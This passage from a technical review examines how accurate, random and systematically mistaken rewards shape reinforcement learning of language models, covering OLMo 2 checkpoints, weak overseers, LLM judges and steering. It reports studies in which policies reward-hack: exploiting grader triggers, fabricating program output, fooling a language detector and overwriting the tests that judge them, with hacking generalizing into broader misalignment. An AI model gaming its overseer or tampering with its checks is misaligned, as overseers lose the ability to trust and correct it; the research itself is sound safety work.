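Accurate verdicts rarely change the policy at the highest and lowest pass rates in the table. This does little harm at a pass rate of 0.99, because the policy has little left to learn. At 0.001, only about one group in 63 provides a signal, even though the policy still has almost everything to learn.

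*LatentRevise* (2026) calls a problem *zero-hit* when every sampled response fails. A practitioner's account, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a training run in which every problem was zero-hit. The task was far beyond the base model's ability, so the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps and the model learned nothing.

Mistaken verdicts do much more damage when successes are rare. Over 1,000 groups at a pass rate of 0.001, an accurate overseer would accept about 16 responses, all of them correct. An overseer that misjudges 5% of responses would accept about 15 correct responses and 800 incorrect ones. GRPO reinforces a group's only accepted response equally strongly whether it is right or wrong. Random errors still cancel on average, because the overseer also rejects 95% of wrong answers, but the variation caused by 800 incorrect acceptances can obscure the effect of the 15 correct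 ones.

Nearly all of this damage comes from false acceptances. Wrongly rejecting 5% of correct responses removes, on average, less than one of the 16 successes. To accept no more wrong answers than right ones, the overseer needs a false acceptance rate of at most about 0.1%, the same as the pass rate. An overseer reliable enough for familiar problems may therefore accept far too many wrong answers to teach a rare ability.

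If the base model lacks the ability, an accurate overseer rejects every response and leaves the policy unchanged. An overseer with a 5% error rate still gives mixed verdicts on 56% of groups, and every response it reinforces is wrong.

### Three stages in the development of OLMo 2

Mao and colleagues studied how a model's response to accurate and random rewards changes as pretraining proceeds. They used checkpoints (copies saved during training) that the developers of OLMo 2 had released for the seven-billion-parameter model. Of these, 25 came from pretraining, which was mostly on web text, and 12 came from *mid-training*, a later and shorter phase on curated and task-focused data.

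Mao and colleagues ran GRPO from each checkpoint on arithmetic word problems that a program generated from templates. Four runs used accurate rewards, and eight assigned rewards by coin toss. Each run lasted 500 steps, with one problem and four responses per step. The table gives the percentage of 200 held-out problems that the model solved at seven of the checkpoints. The averages come from the published scores of the individual runs.

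| Tokens of training | Before RL | Accurate rewards, average | Random rewards, average | Random rewards, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | 82.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 99.4 | 40.3 | 77.5 |
| 21 billion into mid-training | 26.0 | 99.5 | 39.3 | 89.5 |
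| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5 | 99.4 | 13.8 | 23.5 |

The study divides this development into three stages. A *dormant* checkpoint gains almost nothing from either accurate or random rewards. A *receptive* one gains from accurate rewards but hardly at all from random ones. An *autodidactic* (self-taught) one can gain from both.

Random rewards were less dependable in the third stage than its name suggests. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, accurate rewards raised the score by an average of 76 points and random rewards by 3.7. At four of these checkpoints, random rewards lowered the score on average. Of the 96 random-reward runs, 15 ended with a score of at least 50%, and another 20 reached that level but later fell below it. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended that high, so mid-training did make a difference, but mainly to the score a lucky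 run could reach.

Mid-training included GSM8K-style problems, so the change may reflect practice at this kind of task rather than a general improvement. Unlike the accurate-reward runs, the random-reward runs also had a small extra term in their training objective, so differences between their results may not be due to the reward alone.

Test accuracy before training did not predict how much a checkpoint could learn from accurate rewards. The model scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, yet accurate rewards added 1.8 points at the earlier checkpoint and 27.6 at the later one. The 3.5% scores count only the model's most probable answer to each problem. The later checkpoint may have produced more correct answers among its less probable ones, or it may have learned more from each correct answer.

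A smaller experiment suggests that a few hundred verdicts can matter at this point. Mao and colleagues gave an early mid-training checkpoint accurate rewards for 50 steps, or 400 verdicts, followed by 450 steps of rewards decided by coin toss. Three of the five runs ended between 54% and 90.5%. The other two reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100, then fell to 1% and 3% under the random rewards. When the first 50 steps used reversed verdicts, no run scored above 27.5% at any test. The difference is not statistically significant with five runs in each condition, but it is what one would expect if a short period of accurate feedback can establish an ability that random feedback can later destroy.

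### Identical training material, different results

The gains from random rewards might depend on which responses a checkpoint writes, or on how it changes when trained on them. To separate these possibilities, Mao and colleagues had the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each write four responses to 500 problems. They then trained both models on both sets of responses, using the same coin tosses as rewards, and repeated the procedure 16 times.

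| Source of responses | Model trained | Score before | Average score after | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5 | 27.2 | 57.0 |

The mid-trained model gained more on average from either set of responses, so the number of correct responses that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the whole difference. However, the statistical support is thin, as only one of six planned tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, both models trained on the pretrained model's responses, and the mid-trained model's score changed more, whether up or down (13.6 points against 1.8). The tests did not establish that the mid-trained model was more likely to improve.

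Part of this variation could arise because random updates can change accuracy on average even when the updates themselves average to zero. If a step in one direction raises accuracy by 10 points and an equal step in the opposite direction lowers it by 2, the average effect is a gain of 4 points. Mao and colleagues derive a version of this result in which the average change depends on the spread of the random steps and the curvature of the model's behaviour, either of which can differ between checkpoints. They offer it as intuition, since the accuracy of a model's most probable answers changes in jumps rather than smoothly. Clipping does not seem to be necessary for large gains, since in an earlier set of runs where it never took effect, five of 15 random-reward runs with groups of four gained more than 10 points.

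The study's scoring method is a more serious problem. The pretrained model often invented another question after answering the first, and the scoring program could take a number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything after a new question began, the pretrained model's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the mid-trained model's rose only to 14.5%. Training with random rewards then lowered the pretrained model's average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose responses it trained on, and raised the mid-trained model's to 38.4% or 39.3%.

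So the pretrained model could already do arithmetic. Much of its rise from 2.5% to 82% under accurate rewards probably came from learning to stop after its answer, which makes the receptive stage weaker evidence about learning to reason. The accuracy of the rewards still mattered, because random rewards mostly could not teach the model to stop.

The high scores under random rewards also depend on lenient scoring. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or above fell below 50% when the scoring program required the answer on its own line in the requested format, and 11 fell to zero. These policies had become better at producing the right number but ignored the formatting instruction.

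### The proof about random rewards, and the problem of choosing the best run

Mao and colleagues prove that a model cannot learn which answers are correct from coin-toss rewards. If two runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same problems, coin tosses and random numbers for sampling, they produce the same first responses, even if one has the correct answer key and the other a false one. Those responses earn the same rewards because the coin tosses don't depend on the key. The first update is therefore the same, as are the next responses, and so on until training ends. Since changing the key never changes the trained policy, the rewards cannot have added any information about the key to the policy. In the notation used earlier, I(K; θ | θ₀) is zero.

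The trained policy may still be able to do things the base model could not. The wording of a mathematics problem determines its answer, so a model can get better at solving such problems without anyone telling it the answers.

The proof also requires that nobody use the answers to choose the problems or decide when to stop. Filtering the problems by pass rate, as Rahman and colleagues did, would introduce information about correctness even if every later reward were random.

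Reporting the best run breaks the same rule. Choosing one of N runs conveys at most log₂ N bits, so choosing the best of 16 by test score can supply up to 4 bits about correctness. When the mid-trained model learned from the pretrained model's responses, the 16 runs averaged 18.0%, but the best scored 80.0%. Coin tosses produced all 16 policies, but identifying the best one required an answer key. Whoever uses the key to choose a run acts as an overseer, judging whole policies instead of single responses.

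The best run can show a gain even when the average falls. When random tokens replaced the questions but the mathematics instruction stayed, the best run reached 68.5%, but the average of all 32 runs fell from 20.5% to 17.5%. A developer who trains once on random rewards should expect a result closer to the average.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities even when the rewards are accurate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not. They compared how often base models and their trained versions solved a problem at least once in k attempts (pass@k). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens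 or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

A model with 128 attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. They found at least one correct derivation for 24 of the 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

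Over the course of one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Training had concentrated the policy on solutions it could already find and made others harder to reach. Distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k above the base model's at every k tested, so the smaller model was capable of learning more.

A small test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this view. The test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training, when it gave its most probable answer, but got right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Its average pass rate on them was 23.5%, so training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often.

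An overseer can add information even if every solution already exists in the base model, so these results don't necessarily support the argument from corrupted rewards. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts. Picking out that one response takes 8 bits of information. A coin toss would accept it half the time, along with about 128 failures, and a majority vote would probably reinforce a mistake. A policy's entire improvement might therefore come from accurate verdicts, even if the policy never goes beyond what its base model could occasionally do.

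Yue and colleagues did not test corrupted rewards in their main experiments, so their results cannot show how much of the single-attempt gain required accurate rewards. Even if there is a low limit on what training can achieve, any share of that gain could have depended on accurate rewards.

Advocates of prolonged training, including ProRL's developers, reply that most of the runs in this debate were too short to create new abilities. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would surpass the base model. They found that increasing the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training to formatting and similar habits, and reports that sustained training adds a modest improvement in reasoning. Longer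 runs on accurate rewards can show whether new abilities appear, but only matched runs on corrupted rewards would show whether those abilities depend on the rewards being accurate.

### Combining skills the model already has

A model might also acquire a new ability by combining old ones. For example, it may be able to use a list of facts to find someone's teacher or where a person lives, but not where someone's teacher lives. Mao and colleagues tested questions of this kind and, unlike Yue and colleagues, compared accurate rewards with random ones. Each prompt listed eight facts about invented people and cities, so the model could not have memorized the answers. About half the test questions required one fact and the rest required two.

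After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 2 answered 3% of the questions correctly. Two runs trained with accurate rewards reached 97.0% and 97.5%, and the better one answered 94 of the 96 two-fact questions correctly. Eight runs trained with random rewards averaged 9.0%, and the best reached 26.0%, about what random guessing among the four cities would score. The correctness-dependent share of the gain was therefore about 94%.

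The starting score of 3% is so far below chance that the model must often have failed to give a city in a form the scoring program recognized. Learning the format probably accounts for some of the gain. The runs with accurate verdicts also trained directly on two-fact questions, and without a pass@k test, it is unknown whether the base model could already combine the facts occasionally. The experiment does show that accurate verdicts made the model combine them reliably at a point in pretraining when random verdicts did not.

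Random rewards were still not a dependable substitute for accurate rewards at the four mid-training checkpoints, which started between 46.5% and 66.0%. Every run on accurate rewards reached at least 99%. With random rewards, the average score fell at all four checkpoints, though individual runs reached as high as 81%.

The same checkpoint can also be at different stages for different tasks. With accurate rewards, the checkpoint at 462 billion tokens learned to look up facts almost perfectly, but its arithmetic score rose by less than two points. In programming, three mid-training checkpoints solved no test problems with their most probable answers, yet training with accurate rewards raised their scores to between 18.5% and 27.0%. Training needed some correct answers to reward, and these must have been among the less probable ones, so a score of zero on an ordinary test does not prove that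 a model lacks an ability.

### Starting from no successes

When sampling produces no successes, developers have to change something other than the accuracy of the rewards. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied a graph search task that the base model never solved. Methods that reward intermediate progress, encourage varied responses or assign credit to particular steps all failed. After easier problems were added to the training set, with no change to the algorithm, the model learned from them and eventually solved the hard ones.

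Rewards for partial success helped in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). Each task had several tests, and the base model never passed all of them on any task. The researchers first rewarded each response by the share of tests it passed, until the model occasionally passed them all. They then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and pass@k eventually improved by nearly 100 percentage points over the starting model.

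This is a strong counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen what a base model already does, at least as measured by pass@k. Partial credit helps only when some failed attempts earn more than others and the higher-scoring ones lead towards a full solution, which may explain why the two studies disagree about it.

Accurate verdicts should also matter most during the 450 steps of waiting. At a success rate of 0.5%, an overseer that is wrong 5% of the time would accept about ten wrong responses for every right one. The published learning curve shows the results of using the tests as a reward, but not how many errors the method could tolerate.

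### How the value of verdicts changes with ability

An overseer's verdicts make no difference while the model lacks an ability, become decisive once it sometimes succeeds, and become redundant when it already tends toward the right answer. OLMo 2's arithmetic results roughly follow this pattern. At 34 billion tokens there was almost no gain, so the share of it that depends on rewarding correct answers is meaningless. That share is about 95% at the end of pretraining and 69% at the start of mid-training.

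The evidence is weakest for the last part of this course. The share was back above 100% by the end of the mid-training checkpoints, because random rewards made the model worse on average. Across all 12 it was about 95%. The clearest cases of redundancy are still Qwen's mathematics models on familiar tests and Gao's simulation, in which majority votes nearly matched correct rewards. A model that can improve without accurate verdicts may still improve much less reliably than one that receives them.

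Whether an ability is absent or merely rare depends partly on the developer's choices. Further pretraining, easier problems or partial credit can turn an absent ability into a rare one, and each reflects someone's judgment about what the model should learn. For the hardest tasks, the people who make these decisions influence the policy before the overseer's verdicts have any effect.

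## Whether insensitivity makes a weak overseer's mistakes harmless

If an overseer's verdicts barely shape a policy, the overseer's mistakes should barely shape it either. The strongest version of this safety corollary would solve much of the problem of supervising models that outperform their overseers. If the base model behaved well, an overseer who marked a third of a stronger model's answers wrongly would still end up with a well-behaved model, and even a hostile overseer could do little damage, because training would mostly bring out what the model had learned in pretraining.

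A weak overseer's mistakes are largely harmless when they are random, because random errors cancel over many responses. Even heavy random error can leave a model's abilities intact. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the verdicts on 40% of groups, Qwen3 8B's peak first-attempt success on programming problems was 75.6%, compared with about 81% with accurate verdicts, but it solved as many problems within 16 attempts as it did with accurate verdicts.

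However, errors cancel only because the policy follows the average verdict. If an overseer always makes the same mistake on a certain kind of response, the average includes that mistake, and the policy will probably follow it too.

### Predictable mistakes in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by building known mistakes into an otherwise accurate overseer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 problems per step and four responses to each. No problem was repeated, so the models could not memorize wrong labels. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on 500 new problems.

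| Overseer's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct responses that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
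| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With "python" as the trigger, Qwen ended 20 points below where it started. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 16 attempts fell from 86.2% before training to 4.0% afterwards. So a decent prior did not prevent this kind of bad grading from harming the model. The policy had learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up its output.

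"Certainly" did much less harm. Qwen learned to open with the word and then do mostly correct arithmetic, and it could still solve 90.0% of the problems within 16 attempts. Its single-attempt score rose by 43.7 points, but this overstates what it learned. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often, raises the untrained model's score to 53.3%. Compared with that score, training with the faulty overseer added 11 points and accurate training added 32.

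Predictable rejections had little effect on accuracy, even when they were nearly universal. One overseer rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant almost all of them. This slowed learning and greatly changed what the policies wrote. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

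The same pattern appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters. The setting is still artificial because Egashira and colleagues chose the mistakes by hand and used only one kind of problem.

### Which mistakes a policy adopts

Two properties of the untrained model largely predicted the damage: how often it already produced the trigger, and whether its responses containing the trigger tended to be correct. Egashira and colleagues measure the second with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from an accurate overseer. Suppose four of eight responses to a problem are correct, so accurate verdicts give each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger appears in three correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3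 − 1)/4, or 0.5. If it appears in one correct response and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.5.

They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
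| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct work spread through the policy's responses and caused its performance to plateau. Among phrases associated with wrong answers, the rarer ones disappeared as the policy learned to solve the problems, while the more common ones could come to dominate its responses. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had nearly the same conditional advantage, but "Let me verify" did almost no harm, while "reason step by" ruined the policy, which learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering.

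Error rates measured before training would not have given much warning. The overseer that accepted "reason step by" never rejected a correct response and accepted at most about 15% of wrong ones at the start, so J was at least 0.85. Lv and colleagues' Qwen model had learned well from random errors with a J of 0.2. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues used one overseer that accepted near-misses on both sides of the correct answer and one that accepted them on only one side. The second made fewer mistakes but trained worse policies, probably because it taught them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

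The mistake also had to be consistent to make training collapse completely. When the overseer accepted wrong responses containing "python" 80% of the time, training slowed a great deal, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the mistake, and training worked nearly as well as with accurate verdicts. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on which responses are correct, not on how often the overseer makes the mistake. A simpler explanation is that a wrong response containing "python" received half the reward of a correct one on average, so solving the problem was still the better strategy.

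### Why random errors cancel and repeatable ones accumulate

If mistakes also depend on features of the response y that are unrelated to correctness, the average verdict is no longer the β + J·C of random errors but

β + J·C + e(y),

where e(y) is the extra credit or penalty that y receives for those features. This last term pushes the policy towards whatever the overseer wrongly favours. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive an equivalent leftover term for their own method of correcting reward errors. Their correction removes the effect of known error rates but leaves this term in place.

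More training reduces the relative effect of random errors but not of repeatable ones, which add up as steadily as the push towards correct answers.

A trigger also has an advantage over correct answers because it works on every problem. In a batch of 256 responses, a phrase with a frequency of 12.8% appears in about 33. If the overseer always accepts it, all 33 push the policy towards the same few words, while correct responses to 64 different sums have less in common.

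The process then reinforces itself. As the trigger spreads, the overseer accepts more wrong responses, until it accepts every response in nearly every group and the policy gets no guidance about which answers are right. When Egashira and colleagues used an overseer that accepted answers that were close enough, it was accepting almost every wrong response by about step 50.

In most cases where training would otherwise have levelled off, using an accurate overseer on one step in ten let it keep improving, though with a delay. Egashira and colleagues had to use the accurate overseer on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

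### Language models as judges

Results are mixed for overseers whose mistakes occur naturally. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined errors in a widely used set of programming tests.

Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20, and that false acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. The flaws were specific to particular problems, so the policy could not learn a general way to exploit them.

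Language models that act as judges tend to have weaknesses that a policy can exploit across many problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with ten training runs on a mathematics dataset, identical except for the random seed. In five of them, the policy collapsed, mostly within about 170 steps, onto outputs that the judge wrongly accepted. The other five did not collapse, so a developer who trained only once could easily have concluded that the judge was safe. In another experiment, 94% of a policy's outputs came to exploit a single weakness in the judge.

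Retraining the judge on its known mistakes cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 over ten seeds and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a fresh search found new inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A judge can do harm without causing a collapse. Cai and colleagues trained four models with either a rule-based checker or a language model as judge, and averaged their scores on six mathematics tests. All four models scored lower with the judge than with the checker. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the checker but only to 29.6% with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the checker but fell to 8.7% with the judge.

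Training with the judge's rewards brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 62.5% on MATH-500, whereas Shao and colleagues brought the same base model to 70.8% with rewards set by coin tosses. The two teams used the same training problems and got almost identical results with accurate or rule-based rewards (78.5% and 78.9%), though their training settings differed. A judge that can often recognize a correct answer may therefore train a worse policy than a coin toss, which has no bias toward particular answers for the policy to exploit.

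A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses only roughly predicts how it will perform in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based overseers were more accurate than rules in such tests but easier for a policy to exploit. Overseers that only classified responses were much harder to exploit than those that wrote out a judgment. Better judges do help. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Plesner and colleagues' policy peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real unit tests, although each judge had only one run. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based overseer became highly important when answers were hard to check. Weak overseers are also most likely to be used on those tasks.

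### Costs outside the trained task

Mistakes in marking mathematics can also affect abilities that the overseer never judged. Cai and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general benchmarks before and after mathematics training:

| Benchmark | Before training | Accurate verdicts | Noisy verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7 | 61.1 | 50.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 73.9 | 73.9 | 43.9 |
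| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 33.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.4 | 29.1 | 19.4 |

If the noisy run used the study's default settings, its errors were random, with 10% of wrong responses accepted and 20% of correct ones rejected. Even random errors would then do more harm than the mathematics scores suggest. But the policy may not have lost all this knowledge. Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so its 19.4% suggests that the policy no longer always answered in a form the test could read. Cai and colleagues' two corrections for reward errors each restored all four scores to about their original level, so damage on this scale is avoidable.

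Changes in a policy's aims would be more worrying than lower test scores. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the overseer judges a task, without doing the task as intended. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in training also became more broadly misaligned, behaving badly in situations unrelated to the flaw. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple, openly available training environment, with four or five runs per condition. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalizes widely.

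*Shallow Beliefs* also found that the wider misalignment depended on how the developer presented the task. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable, reduced it, as did removing the flaws from the environment. Training the model beforehand on synthetic documents meant to have a similar effect did not work, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the intended belief. The environment was designed to induce reward hacking, so these results show what can follow once a policy exploits an overseer, but they don't measure how often policies will begin to do so.

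If this finding holds for other models, it is a serious problem for the safety corollary. An overseer that accepts a faulty program makes a small mistake about programming, but a policy that learns to rely on such mistakes may change in ways that no programming test would show.

### Models that do not find the mistake

A defender of the corollary can reply that a flaw does no harm until a policy finds it, and weaker models often don't. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty overseer worked as well as an accurate one. In an environment Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could overwrite the tests used to judge it, but only two of eight models learned to do so. In a third experiment, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and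 never exploited the other two.

This protection depends on the policy's limitations and the length of training. Egashira and colleagues sampled 128,000 responses in each run. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 13 times in such a run and about 1,300 times in a run 100 times as long. A more capable model can also produce more kinds of response that might deceive an overseer.

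Stronger models also make errors that are harder to catch. In a test cited by Gupta and Joshi, an overseer without an answer key rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. The test did not involve reinforcement learning, where a policy could also learn which errors the overseer misses.

Difficult tasks weaken the protection further. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, rare triggers associated with wrong answers faded because the policy could earn reward by learning arithmetic. If a task is so hard that the policy almost never succeeds, it may be rewarded only when the overseer accepts a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to tamper with their tests did so most readily when they could rarely earn reward honestly.

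A policy can also learn to exploit a flaw from examples in its training data. Researchers trained six models on another model's responses, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, and then ran reinforcement learning in the test-overwriting environment. Two models, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

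### Dependence on the prior

Those two collapses also illustrate that a policy shaped by its prior is only as safe as that prior. This objection would hold even if verdicts had no influence, because the corollary assumes that the base model already behaves well. If the base model sometimes hides its mistakes or claims to have run checks that it skipped, training may make this worse even when the overseer's verdicts have no effect, because clipping can make common behaviours more common, whether good or bad.

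The model's prior also determines which mistakes are dangerous. Rewarding the word "python" improved Shao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was right more often when it wrote code. When Egashira and colleagues' overseer rewarded the same word as well as correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B's arithmetic collapsed. A developer who had seen only the first result might have thought that rewarding "python" was harmless.

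To rely on the corollary, a developer would therefore need to know what the base model tends to do on the relevant tasks and whether those tendencies are good. On easy tasks, people can find this out by checking a sample of responses. On tasks where the model outperforms its overseer, they would have to judge the same kind of response that the overseer can't judge reliably.

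## Whether insensitivity leaves a weak overseer unable to steer

If a weak overseer's verdicts barely affect the policy, its mistakes look harmless, but it also cannot use those verdicts to correct the policy. This second, more worrying conclusion is the steering corollary. Suppose a base model tends to state guesses as facts, and the overseer rejects every answer that does so. According to the corollary, training on these rejections would do little to stop the model from stating guesses as facts.

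Most experiments with corrupted rewards are a poor test of whether a weak overseer can steer a policy, because they measure accuracy in mathematics, where the base model already tends towards the answers the overseer accepts. The trained policy can therefore give those answers even if the overseer's rewards did little to change it.

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the base model, training multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a factor set by its extra reward and the strength of the penalty. Suppose the factor is 20 and the base model shows the behaviour in 90% of its responses. An overseer who favours the behaviour raises the odds from 9 to 180 and the frequency to 99.4%, a change of about 9 percentage points. An overseer who opposes it just as strongly lowers the odds to 0.45 and the frequency to 31%, a change of 59 points. An experimenter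 who tested only the first overseer would wrongly conclude that verdicts contribute little. A fair test of the corollary therefore needs to reward behaviour that the base model rarely shows.

### Rewards that oppose the prior

Several of the experiments on reward errors include such cases. The table estimates the number of verdicts from the length of each run.

| Experiment | What the verdicts favoured | Verdicts | Result on new problems |
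|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Correct sums, but not in English | 128,000 | Switched from English to Chinese |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | Correct sums, or any response with "reason step by" | 128,000 | Accuracy fell from 16% to 2% |
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Wrong programs slightly more than correct ones | About 160,000 | Problems solved fell from 12.8% to 0.16% |
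| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct answers | About 154,000 | Use of code fell from 65% to 50%; under random rewards it rose to 80% |

Qwen's switch to Chinese comes closest to the steering an overseer would intend, whereas OLMo3-7B only learned to fool the same overseer's language detector. Qwen could change language because training sampled so many responses. If only one response in 1,000 had been correct and not in English, a step of 256 responses would still have had a 23% chance of containing one, so the overseer would have had one to accept every four or five steps on average.

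Gupta and Joshi describe two more cases, both with language models as judges. In one, the judge scored responses against a rubric (a list of criteria). Negating the criteria lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out caused only a gradual decline. In the other, the experiment with eight artificial biases, the policies learned to exploit six. Biases less related to the task took longer to have an effect. If that holds generally, an overseer will need more verdicts to teach a preference that has little to do with solving the problem.

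These results contradict the steering corollary as a general claim. They are weaker evidence of how widely a new behaviour spreads, because the tests in the table used the same kind of problems as training. They don't show, for example, whether Qwen would also answer a history question in Chinese. The tests also didn't cover refusals or stated preferences, which earlier training may have fixed more firmly than a choice of language. Except for Shao and colleagues' comparison, they mostly involve planted mistakes, and none is a full disagreement test, in which two overseers with opposite wishes train copies of one model.

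### How accurate a judge has to be

An overseer who can change a policy may still change it for the worse. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between a judge's accuracy and the policy it trains. They built a test of 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had at least two people check every label. They used five of the judges they had tested to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. All five were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether a response matched it.

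Because half of the responses in the test are correct, J equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on a harder set of 1,000 responses that strong models had disagreed about.

| Judge | Accuracy | J | Accuracy on disputed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% |
| math-verify, a rule-based program | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% |
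| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the training results as a threshold, saying that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training and those with 92% or more improved it. Yan and colleagues more cautiously report significant gains with the two best judges and say that weaker models "may even degrade" the policy. They tested no judge between 81% and 92%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range, and it could be different for another policy or subject.

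It is surprising that a judge with a J of 0.62 did harm, since Lv and colleagues' Qwen model learned well from rewards with random errors and a J of 0.2. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to bias in the weaker judges' rewards. The overall figure may also overstate a judge's accuracy during training if the policy writes more of the responses that are difficult for the judge, and Qwen3-1.7B was right about only half of the disputed ones. An overall figure can also understate a judge's accuracy on one kind of question. The rule-based program scored 85.6% on numerical answers but 55.0% on multiple-choice ones, so it may judge mathematics much better than its average suggests.

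A more serious problem for oversight is that these judges were given the correct answer. Yan and colleagues also tested 12 language models without it. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, and the best of the 12 reached 80.2%. If the same threshold applied, none of them was accurate enough to improve the policy without the answer.

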